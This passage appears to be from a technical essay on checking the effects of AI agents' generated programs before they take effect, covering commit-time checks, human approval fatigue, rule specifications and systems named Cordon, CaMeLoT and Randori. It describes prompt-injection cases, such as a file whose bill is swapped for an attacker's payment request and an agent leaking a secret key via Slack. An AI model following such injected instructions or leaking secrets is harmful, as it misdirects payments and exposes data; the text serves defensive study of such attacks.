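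Transactions don't establish that an effect is right. Atomix would hold a transfer to the wrong supplier until the task was complete and then send it, unless the developers had added a check. The moment before commit is a good time for such a check because all the proposed effects are visible together.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that keeps changes to files in a separate copy, queues outgoing messages and examines the whole task before releasing anything. In one case, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a Slack message. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could send the secret to people who shouldn't have it. In a test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so the perfect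 score is weak evidence about other risks.

A person can also approve effects before they happen. Willison quotes CaMeL's designers, who warn of "user fatigue", in which people who see too many requests start accepting everything. The Claude Code study supports this concern, since testers who had already seen many requests refused fewer of the dangerous ones.

A mediator can make approval more useful by requesting it less often. Suppose a company pays 200 invoices a month, and 195 of them match both an approved amount and a known account. A person then has to review only the other five, and the mediator can show what is unusual about each. Cordon also ties each approval to one action, one recipient and a limited time, so a program can't use an approval for one recipient to pay another.

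### Who writes the rules for a task nobody foresaw?

The mediator needs a specification, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it will enforce a faulty one. If the register contains the wrong account for the printing firm, the mediator will refuse every payment to the firm's real account and allow payments to the wrong one. This problem is more serious for runtime code generation than for drivers. A disk has a short list of operations, but developers use generated programs largely because they can't predict what users will ask for.

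Effects can be checked partly because rules apply to them rather than to tasks. Users may make a thousand different requests, but the app may have only one function that pays money. Its developers can write rules for that function before release, such as a list of permitted recipients and a daily limit.

Such rules can show that a payment is permitted, but not that it is correct. Suppose a manager asks the app to reimburse four employees for what each spent on a trip, and the receipts total €1,000. The mediator can check that all four work for the company and that the payments total €1,000, but both checks still pass if the program swaps two people's amounts. To catch the swap, the mediator would have to calculate each person's amount from the receipts, which is the job the developers gave the generated program.

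Nikolaou and colleagues try to derive rules from the request. In their system, CaMeLoT, a model selects from a fixed set of rule templates, such as "only the requested kinds of effect may occur", and ordinary code translates them into formal logic. A checker then checks the whole plan against these rules before any tool runs. This could stop a reimbursement program from also changing a password. But the model can misunderstand the request when choosing rules, and the templates mostly cover which tools run and in what order.

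Some requests deliberately make the agent's actions depend on instructions in outside text. Garby and colleagues tested their own agent, Randori, on banking tasks that included paying a bill described in a file. Randori's model can mark such data as acceptable when it writes the program, before it has read any of it. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori solved 36 of 48 tasks with this option and 30 without it. Across three models with the option available, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the attacker had replaced the bill with a different payment request.

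Tracking the source of the data can't prevent that attack, because the real bill and the false one come from the same file. A supplier register could, but only for suppliers the company already knows. For a new supplier, somebody has to confirm the account through another channel, for example by calling a phone number that didn't come from the bill.

The trades app shows a limit of mediation. The disk mediator can refuse block 200 because the request names block 100, but when a parser reads 4 March as 3 April, the harness has no correct date to compare it with.
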